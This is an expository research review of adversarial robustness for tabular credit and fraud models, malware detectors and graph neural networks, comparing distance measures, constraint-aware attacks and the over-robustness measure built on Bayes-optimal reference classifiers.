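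Often no rule determines the label. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Lending Club records to predict whether borrowers will default. Nobody can observe whether a borrower who defaulted on $10,000 would have repaid $9,000, so we can't check the assumption that this change preserves the label.

The label can also depend on facts outside the record. Suppose two applicants each report $5,000 more income than before, one because of a pay rise and the other because of a lie. Their records change in the same way, but only the pay rise could justify a new decision. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) studies applicants who misreport their details, and lets attacks alter only the columns that applicants control. A false income doesn't change the applicant's ability to repay, however large the lie, but asking for a smaller amount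 changes the loan itself.

### Distances that take account of the columns

The simplest fix is to divide each change by its column's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is $8,000 for loan amounts and $250 for instalments, the impossible change has a scaled length of 0.004 and the ordinary one 0.18. The units no longer matter, but the impossible change is still much smaller.

Scaling also ignores the fact that large loans tend to have large instalments. The Mahalanobis distance takes such correlations into account. For scaled changes a and b in two columns with correlation ρ, it is

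√((a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²))

When two columns have a correlation of 0.95, raising both by 0.2 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 0.20. Raising one by 0.2 and lowering the other by 0.2 gives 1.26, although the ℓ2 length is 0.28 in both cases. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore larger for unusual combinations, but it doesn't rule them out. Lowering the instalment by $1 gives a distance of only 0.013, a tenth of the 0.13 for the smaller loan.

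Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, put these measures into one general form. They replace the usual limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with

‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε

where Ω is a matrix that stretches the change before the norm measures it. A suitable Ω gives the Mahalanobis distance. If Ω contains only one weight per column, a column with weight 2 can change by at most ε/2, and one with weight 0.5 by up to 2ε. A mask can freeze the columns that an attacker can't alter.

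The weights still need a justification. Erdemir and colleagues allow larger changes to the columns that matter most to the prediction. LowProFool, an earlier attack on tables, counts changes to those columns more heavily because it is designed to find changes that a human checker would overlook, according to *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025). Both choices are reasonable for their purposes, so a column's importance doesn't determine its weight. Weights could instead reflect the burden each change puts on the applicant, as in the original definition for spam, but someone would have to measure that burden.

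Erdemir and colleagues trained networks on changes within these reshaped limits and tested them on the records of 1,000 German bank customers. LowProFool produced 155 altered applications from customers with bad credit. At every training budget, the networks trained with reshaped limits caught more of these applications than the network trained with an ordinary norm, but all the rates were between about 60% and 70%. The researchers dropped the unordered categories and treated the remaining 12 columns as continuous, so many of the altered records may not have been possible applications.

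Their certificates show how much a robustness figure depends on the choice of distance. For one network that detects spam accounts on Twitter, they could certify 34.7% of 1,000 accounts with an ordinary norm and 80.2% with the Mahalanobis distance. The second figure is higher because the proof covers a different set of changes.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) combines a scaled ℓ2 distance for numbers with a count of differences for categories. Its tool gives less weight to altered records whose distance from the original exceeds a threshold, and adds a penalty for invalid categories. But each change of category adds 2 to the distance, and the threshold is at least twice the number of categorical columns, so an altered record can differ in every category and still get full weight. The validity checks listed in the paper cover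 only categories, so they would miss the $1 error in the instalment.

### Enforcing the rules during the search

Since no distance reliably excludes impossible records, researchers also write the rules down. For the Lending Club data, Simonetto and colleagues list 94 limits on single values, 19 columns that can't change and 10 relations between columns. They turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when a record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. If two quantities must be equal, the penalty is the difference between them, so the instalment that is $1 too low has a penalty of 1 before scaling.

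They used this idea to build two attacks. C-PGD uses projected gradient descent to increase the loss minus the penalties. MoEvA2 is a genetic search that starts from copies of the original record and looks for versions that get a wrong decision, stay close to the original and incur no penalty. The table shows the results for a neural network on 4,000 loan applications.

| Attack | Changes the decision | Changes the decision and obeys the rules |
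|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 22.20% | 0% |
| The same, with a solver repairing the result | 0% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| MoEvA2 | 99.90% | 97.48% |

The genetic search found a valid adversarial example for nearly every application. After the researchers retrained the network on valid altered records, the search still succeeded on 85.2% of applications. A tester who ran only the first attack and threw away the invalid records would conclude that the network was perfectly robust.

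Zeng and colleagues measured the same effect in August 2026 with a single attack that could change each scaled column by up to 0.1. They ran it on a neural network with three random seeds. When they filtered out invalid records afterwards, an average of 3.7 valid changes of decision remained. When the attack recalculated the instalment after every step, there were 2,071, and when it also kept fixed the columns that borrowers can't alter, there were 2,832.

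The extra restriction, freezing the borrower's fixed columns, helped the attacker because it made all the altered records valid. Judging by the share of valid results, the attack also changed about 2,830 decisions in the second case, but over a quarter of those altered records broke some other rule. The comparison is slightly flawed because the attack recalculates the instalment after enforcing the budget, and the new value may exceed that budget.

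In data on online payments, enforcing valid categories raised the number of valid changes of decision from 0 to 93.7, but freezing the columns that a fraudster can't control cut it to 4.3. A model that relies on those columns is hard to fool, even if its decision boundary is close to the input in every norm. Zeng and colleagues also note that their budget doesn't represent money, and recommend adding budgets based on an attacker's costs and profits.

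Rules must be identified before an attack can enforce them. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes one attack, CaFA, that extracts rules between columns from the data. CaFA first alters a record without regard to these rules, then uses a logic solver to look for a nearby record that obeys them. But a pattern in past records may not be a real rule. If nobody over 70 in the data has taken a 60-month loan, the attack might wrongly treat such a loan as impossible. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* warns that badly specified rules can let invalid records through or exclude valid ones. The review found only 13 studies that dealt with fixed columns, valid formats and relations between columns together.

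### Measuring how noticeable a change is

He and colleagues compared five attacks designed for images on 11 sets of tabular data, three of which included categories. They attacked logistic regression, a simple neural network and two transformers, with random noise as a baseline. Besides the success rate, they measured four aspects of how noticeable the changes were:

- proximity, the ℓ2 distance from the original record
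- sparsity, the share of columns changed
- deviation, the share of altered records that are outliers by Mahalanobis distance
- sensitivity, the sum of the changes after dividing each by its column's standard deviation

The fast gradient sign method and two iterative versions of it usually succeeded, but they made conspicuous changes. DeepFool had the best balance of success and subtlety. Carlini and Wagner's search made very small changes but often failed. On census records used to predict income, the average ℓ2 distances were at most 0.13 for Carlini and Wagner's search, 0.30 to 0.41 for DeepFool, and 0.64 to 4.42 for the three gradient sign methods. Nearly all the records that the gradient sign methods altered were outliers, compared with 20–46% for DeepFool.

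He and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the norms, since the conspicuous attacks use ℓ∞ and the subtle ones use ℓ2. The setup probably explains much of it, because they ran the ℓ∞ attacks with a fixed budget of 0.3, or 30% of each column's range, while DeepFool stops once it crosses a boundary. Carlini and Wagner's search also looked subtle partly because it sometimes failed, changing no values against logistic regression on two of the data sets.

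A more serious problem is that the overall score can hide bad results. He et al. combine the four measures with a harmonic mean, which they chose so that a bad result on one measure would stand out. But a harmonic mean is most sensitive to low values, and here low values are good. An attack that scores 0.01 on one measure and 0.9 on the other three gets about 0.04, which beats an attack that scores 0.1 on all four. The separate measures on the census data still support ranking DeepFool above the fixed-budget attacks.

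None of the four metrics measures whether a record is possible. The census data have eight categorical columns, which the researchers turned into 99 yes-or-no columns, one for each option. Changing a category turns one option off and another on, so changing all eight would alter only 16 of the 99 columns, or 16%. Projected gradient descent altered about 50% of the 99 columns on average, so many of its records must have had several options selected for the same category, or none.

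### Files that must still work

A malware detector usually receives a list of numbers computed from a program file, such as how many system functions the program uses. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains these lists, from the problem space, which contains the files. Computing a file's features is easy, but recovering a file from its features may be impossible. Several files can have the same features, and some lists match no file. For example, no real program matches a list that names five system functions but gives the total as three.

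Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define an attack as a sequence of changes to the file, subject to four conditions:

- the attacker is able to make the changes
- the file keeps the behaviour that matters to the attacker
- it looks genuine to a person who inspects it
- the changes survive any automatic cleaning before the detector sees the file

None of these conditions limits the size of the change, because a program that still does its damage is still malware. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the definition relies on a set of tests that both versions must pass. If the tests miss a change in behavior, the original label may no longer be correct.

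Changing one feature of a real file usually changes others too. An attacker who aims for a change δ moves the features by δ + η, where η contains the side effects of keeping the file valid. The attacker usually can't calculate η in advance, and it can raise or lower the detector's score. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on real files can exist only if some feature change that obeys the known rules would fool the detector. The converse holds if the attacker can produce a valid file for every such change, which is rarely possible for software. A radius computed on features can therefore be far smaller than any change a real file could undergo.

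For files, one could still define the smallest change by the length of the shortest sequence of permitted changes, as Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) do in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. This measure counts the attacker's steps, though a single step may alter thousands of features.

### Whether training on impossible changes helps

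Realistic attacks are slow. Dyrmishi and colleagues needed about 45 seconds to alter one malware file and check that it still worked, but only 0.002 seconds to alter its features with projected gradient descent. They therefore asked whether training on the faster, unrealistic changes protects a model against realistic ones. The table shows accuracy under a realistic attack after three kinds of training.

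| Task | Ordinary training | Unrealistic changes | Realistic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For text, the unrealistic changes were misspellings and the realistic ones came from TextFooler. Dyrmishi and colleagues call TextFooler realistic because, they say, synonym attacks meet Morris and colleagues' four constraints. But Morris and colleagues had found that TextFooler often broke those constraints, so the text results compare two kinds of flawed change.

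The botnet detectors look for traffic from networks of hijacked computers. None of the unrealistic changes obeyed the rules for such traffic, yet training on them completely protected the detectors against the realistic attack. Both kinds of change moved the records in nearly the same direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.97, and both changed the same feature most, so training on either kind corrected the same weakness.

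For malware, the average cosine similarity was only 0.39, and quadrupling the number of unrealistic examples made no difference. Training on changes that obeyed every known rule between features didn't help either. It left accuracy at 75.8%, and obeying those rules doesn't guarantee that a matching file exists.

The sizes of the changes were also very different. Dyrmishi and colleagues divided the length of each change by the distance from the original to the nearest harmless file that the detector classified correctly. The average ratio was 0.02 for projected gradient descent and 42 for the realistic attack. The paper also lists a standard deviation of 629, apparently in the wrong row, so a few extreme files may account for much of the average of 42. Even so, the training changes may have failed both because they were impossible and because they were far too small.

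Erdemir and colleagues had more success with malicious PDF files. With ordinary training, their network caught 11.1% of files that a realistic attack had altered. Training on feature changes within an ordinary ℓ2 limit raised this to 87.4%, and using the Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 92.9%. Their detector was a neural network with 135 features, while the Windows detector was a random forest (a collection of decision trees) with more than 24,000. Projected gradient descent needs gradients, which a forest doesn't have, so Dyrmishi and colleagues used a separate neural network to compute the changes, which may have missed the forest's weaknesses.

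## Citation networks and the rewiring of a few links

Known formulas rule out many altered loan records, but almost any altered citation network is possible because nearly any paper could cite any other. It is harder to tell whether a node's correct label stays the same after the change.

A graph is a set of nodes with links between them. In Cora, a standard test case, the nodes are 2,708 research papers with 5,278 citation links. Each paper has 1,433 features, which record the words it contains, and its label is one of seven topics. In node classification, a model predicts a paper's topic from its words and links. The links help because papers mostly cite others on their own topic. The average Cora paper has 3.9 links, and 3.2 of them are to papers with the same label. A graph neural network uses the links by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours.

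The usual budget is the number of links an attacker may add or remove, which is an ℓ0 norm. A global budget limits the total for the whole graph, and a local budget limits the changes at each node. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) defines a node's robustness radius as the largest global budget that can't alter the node's predicted class. This radius is one link less than the smallest change that alters the class.

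### When a few links are all the links

A global budget of 5% allows 263 changes on Cora, and the attacker can make them anywhere. Most Cora papers have between two and five links, so this is enough to replace every link of dozens of papers. In tests with a 10% budget, *EvA* (2025) found that two attacks concentrated most of their changes on nodes with few links. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) searched for the fewest changes that would alter the decision on each node. For many nodes, this was less than half their number of neighbours.

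Nobody can look at a drawing of a network of 2,708 papers and see whether such a change matters. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), which introduced the Nettack attack, therefore defined an unnoticeable change as one that preserves certain statistics of the graph, such as the degree distribution, which is the share of nodes with one link, two links and so on.

An attacker can easily keep each paper's number of links unchanged without preserving any labels. Suppose genetics papers A and B are linked, and so are database papers C and D. An attacker can replace these two links with A–D and C–B. Each paper still has the same number of links, but one of its neighbours is now from the other field. Repeating the swap across the graph would turn a network in which papers cite their own field into one in which they cite the other.

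In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested four statistical checks of this kind on Cora. Attackers who chose their links to evade a check lowered its score by 64–100%, and their attacks became at most two percentage points less effective. The checks registered almost nothing until the added links reached 5–12% of the original number. Jo and colleagues propose training a network to recognise added links instead, which detects them better but still doesn't check the label.

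### A synthetic network with a known rule

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, addressed the label directly. They used a reference classifier, a second classifier whose answers stand in for the true labels. To get one they could trust, they generated graphs with a contextual stochastic block model, which works as follows:

1. Assign each of 1,000 nodes to one of two classes by a coin flip.
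2. Draw 21 features for each node from a normal distribution around its class's mean. The two means are K standard deviations apart.
3. Link each pair of nodes with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't.

With these probabilities, the average node has about as many links of each kind as a Cora paper has. For each test, the researchers add one new node in the same way, and the classes of all the other nodes are known.

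Since every probability is known, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the new node belongs to each class. The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the more likely class, and no classifier can be right more often. At K = 1.0, it classifies 68.4% of nodes correctly from the features alone and 91.7% from the features and links together. At K = 5.0, it classifies 99.3% correctly from the features alone, so K controls how much the links matter.

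The "true label" in this study is the most likely class given the altered graph, which isn't always the class assigned by the coin flip. This choice is debatable, because a genetics paper is still about genetics after someone inserts false citations, just as a false income doesn't change an applicant's ability to repay. The definition describes the answer a classifier should give based on the evidence it receives. It fits best where new links reflect a real change. Gosch and colleagues give the example of someone who takes over a social-media account and begins to misuse it.

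Let f be the model, g the reference classifier, G the original graph and G′ an altered graph within the budget. Both definitions require the model to classify the node correctly on G, so f(G) = g(G) for that node.

| Altered graph | Reference classifier | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | g(G′) = g(G) | f(G′) ≠ g(G) |
| Over-robust | g(G′) ≠ g(G) | f(G′) = g(G) |

An over-robust graph is an invariance failure like those in the study of edited digits, with a calculation in place of forty human judges.

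### A node with two links

Suppose the new node has two links, both to nodes of class A, and each class has 500 other nodes. A link to an A node is 0.63/0.15 = 4.2 times as likely if the new node is also in A. Allowing for the slightly different chances of having no link raises this factor slightly, so each link to an A node multiplies the odds of A by 4.22, and each link to a B node divides them by 4.22.

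The two links alone give odds of 4.22², or 17.8 to 1. If a node's features lie exactly at A's mean, they multiply the odds by a further e^(K²/2), which is about 1.65 at K = 1.0.

| Added links to B | Odds of A from the links | Odds of A with the features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.8 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

The most likely class changes from A to B when the third link is rewired. A model that switches to B after one rewiring has a sensitivity failure, and a model that still predicts A after three has an invariance failure.

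Removing a link to A lowers the odds by the same factor as adding one to B, and Gosch and colleagues prove that no other change to the links lowers them faster. Removing both original links and adding one to B would therefore also flip the class. With K = 3.0, the features at A's mean give odds of 90 to 1 by themselves, and flipping the class takes six changes.

### How often common budgets change the class

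The researchers added links from each test node to nodes of the other class and checked whether the test node's most likely class changed. The table shows the percentage of test nodes for which it did.

| Links added | K = 0.5 | K = 1.0 | K = 2.0 | K = 3.0 | K = 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
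| As many as the node has | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Two more than that | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

These budgets are very small by the standards of the field, yet at K = 1.0 a budget of three links is enough to change the class of 46.8% of nodes. The figures count nodes for which at least one permitted change alters the class, so they don't measure the share of all permitted changes that do.

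### Robustness beyond the change of class

To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count how many link changes a model withstands at each node, divide by the node's number of links, and average over the nodes. They then repeat the calculation but stop each count when the most likely class changes. The over-robust share is the fraction by which the second average is lower than the first. If the two-link node above kept its label through five added links, only the first two would be legitimate, and the share for that node would be 3/5.

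The main attack is deliberately weak. It links the node to members of the other class with the most similar features, which tends to change the node's most likely class without changing the model's prediction. When the attack could change as many links as the node had and K was 0.5, 30.3% of the measured robustness of a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard model for graphs, was over-robustness.

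Adding label propagation reduced this to 20.9%. Label propagation repeatedly averages each node's label estimate with those of its neighbours, so that known labels spread along the links. In the combined version, the network's predictions are the starting estimates for the unlabelled nodes.

| Model, at K = 0.5 | Accuracy | Over-robust share, weak attack | The same, Nettack | The same, gradient attack |
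|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores links | 57.2% | 35.6% | 26.4% | – |
| GCN | 71.5% | 30.3% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| GCN with label propagation | 86.1% | 20.9% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Label propagation alone | 89.2% | 13.7% | 5.4% | – |

The accuracy column suggests a reason for much of the over-robustness. At K = 0.5, the GCN's accuracy is far below the best possible, 90.3%. Its input includes the features of a node's neighbours but not their known labels, and at K = 0.5 the features reveal little about class. If the model can't infer the neighbours' classes, it has no good way to detect that the neighbours have changed.

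The results in the last two columns, for Nettack and the gradient attack, are more reassuring. Nettack uses a simpler network to search for damaging links, and the gradient attack uses the gradients of the model under test. Both usually fool a vulnerable model before the most likely class changes, so the ordinary measure mistakenly includes less over-robustness. Under these attacks, the correction left the ranking of models unchanged, except for some swaps between models that were already very close.

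Weak attacks gave different results. With random links to the other class, label propagation ranked last by a wide margin on the ordinary measure, but on the corrected measure it was the most robust method at K = 0.5 and below. The ordinary measure had penalized it for changing its answer when the answer should change. A tester who only wants to rank models can therefore do without true labels if the attack is strong, but judging an attack's strength can be difficult too.

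### Why robustness and accuracy need not conflict

In the ten-bit task described earlier, the usual test penalised a perfect model for its correct changes of answer. Gosch and colleagues prove that their definitions avoid this conflict. They consider a model that minimises

ordinary error + λ · (weighted sum of adversarial and over-robust failures)

for any λ of zero or more. If the reference classifier is Bayes-optimal and the available models include a Bayes-optimal one, every model that minimises this total is Bayes-optimal.

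A Bayes-optimal model agrees with the reference classifier on every graph except for ties, which the proof assumes have probability zero. It therefore has no failures of either kind, and its ordinary error is the lowest possible. Any model that disagrees with it on a non-negligible share of graphs has a higher ordinary error, and the second term can't offset this because it is never negative.

So the result follows almost directly from measuring robustness against the best classifier. It doesn't show that a graph network can represent that classifier or that training would produce it, and it covers only a single node added to a graph with known labels. Optimising robustness alone isn't enough, because a model that always gives the opposite of the Bayes-optimal answer has no adversarial or over-robust graphs. Both definitions require a correct answer to start with.

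### Real networks without a known rule

The method's main limit is that the probabilities that generated a real citation network are unknown. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) acknowledges that there is no clear way to choose the best local budget without knowing them, and leaves the choice to experts in each application.

Gosch and colleagues looked for indirect evidence on Cora-ML, a similar citation network, by linking papers to others on a single different topic and counting how many links a GCN's prediction withstood. For papers with one link, the median was over ten. Label propagation made the predictions much less rigid and lowered accuracy only from 87.1% to 86.7%. On the synthetic graphs, by comparison, the average number of link changes needed to change a node's most likely class was no more than the node's number of links, as long as K was 3 or less.

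They conjecture that the predictions that are hardest to change on real networks are over-robust, which is plausible but hard to confirm. If a paper's words are enough to determine its topic, as the features are at K = 5.0, ten unusual citations needn't change the most likely class. The more detailed plots in their appendix also don't show the smallest change, because they use whichever wrong topic took the most links to reach.

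Unlike many real graphs, the synthetic graphs have few nodes with a very large number of links. The researchers therefore repeated the tests on a second model, in which well-connected nodes attract more links, and found similar over-robustness. Requiring Nettack to preserve the degree distribution in this model made almost no difference.

### What later work has done with the idea

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AHSG*, used the same kind of synthetic graph and reference classifier to test attacks instead of models. Their own attack blends a network's internal representation of a node with those of other nodes in the same class, choosing the blend that most damages the prediction. It then searches for link changes that produce roughly that representation. This is meant to preserve what nodes in the class share and change the rest.

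| Attack | GCN accuracy | Reference classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 92.4% |
| Meta-Self | 65.3% | 81.0% |
| GradArgmax | 63.2% | 80.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 60.7% | 83.2% |
| EpoAtk | 59.7% | 77.4% |
| GraD | 59.3% | 78.3% |
| AHSG | 58.6% | 90.3% |

Four of the five older attacks lowered the reference classifier's accuracy more than the GCN's. Many of the GCN's new "errors" may therefore have been reasonable answers to a changed graph, although overall accuracies can't show whether the two classifiers failed on the same nodes. AHSG lowered the GCN's accuracy by 13.8 points and the reference classifier's by only 2.1, so most of the damage must be genuine sensitivity failures. AHSG also did the most damage on three real citation networks, but the researchers had no reference classifier there to check the labels.

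Jo and colleagues cite the 2023 study but measure detectability, partly because they consider the study difficult to extend to real graphs. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) checks whether nodes still resemble their neighbours after an attack that adds real users from other graphs. Gosch and colleagues had argued that an attacker who changes links can pass such a check by choosing neighbours with similar features, and still change the most likely class.

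Most other recent work has kept the simple count. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) requires an altered graph to stay close to the original in meaning, but typically enforces this by limiting the number of edited links or features. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (November 2026) still defines the permitted changes as a ball around the clean graph, for attackers who tamper with the links or labels used in training. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, questions the budget because real attackers may not be able to rewrite arbitrary links. For example, a researcher can add citations to their own next paper but can't delete citations from other people's papers.
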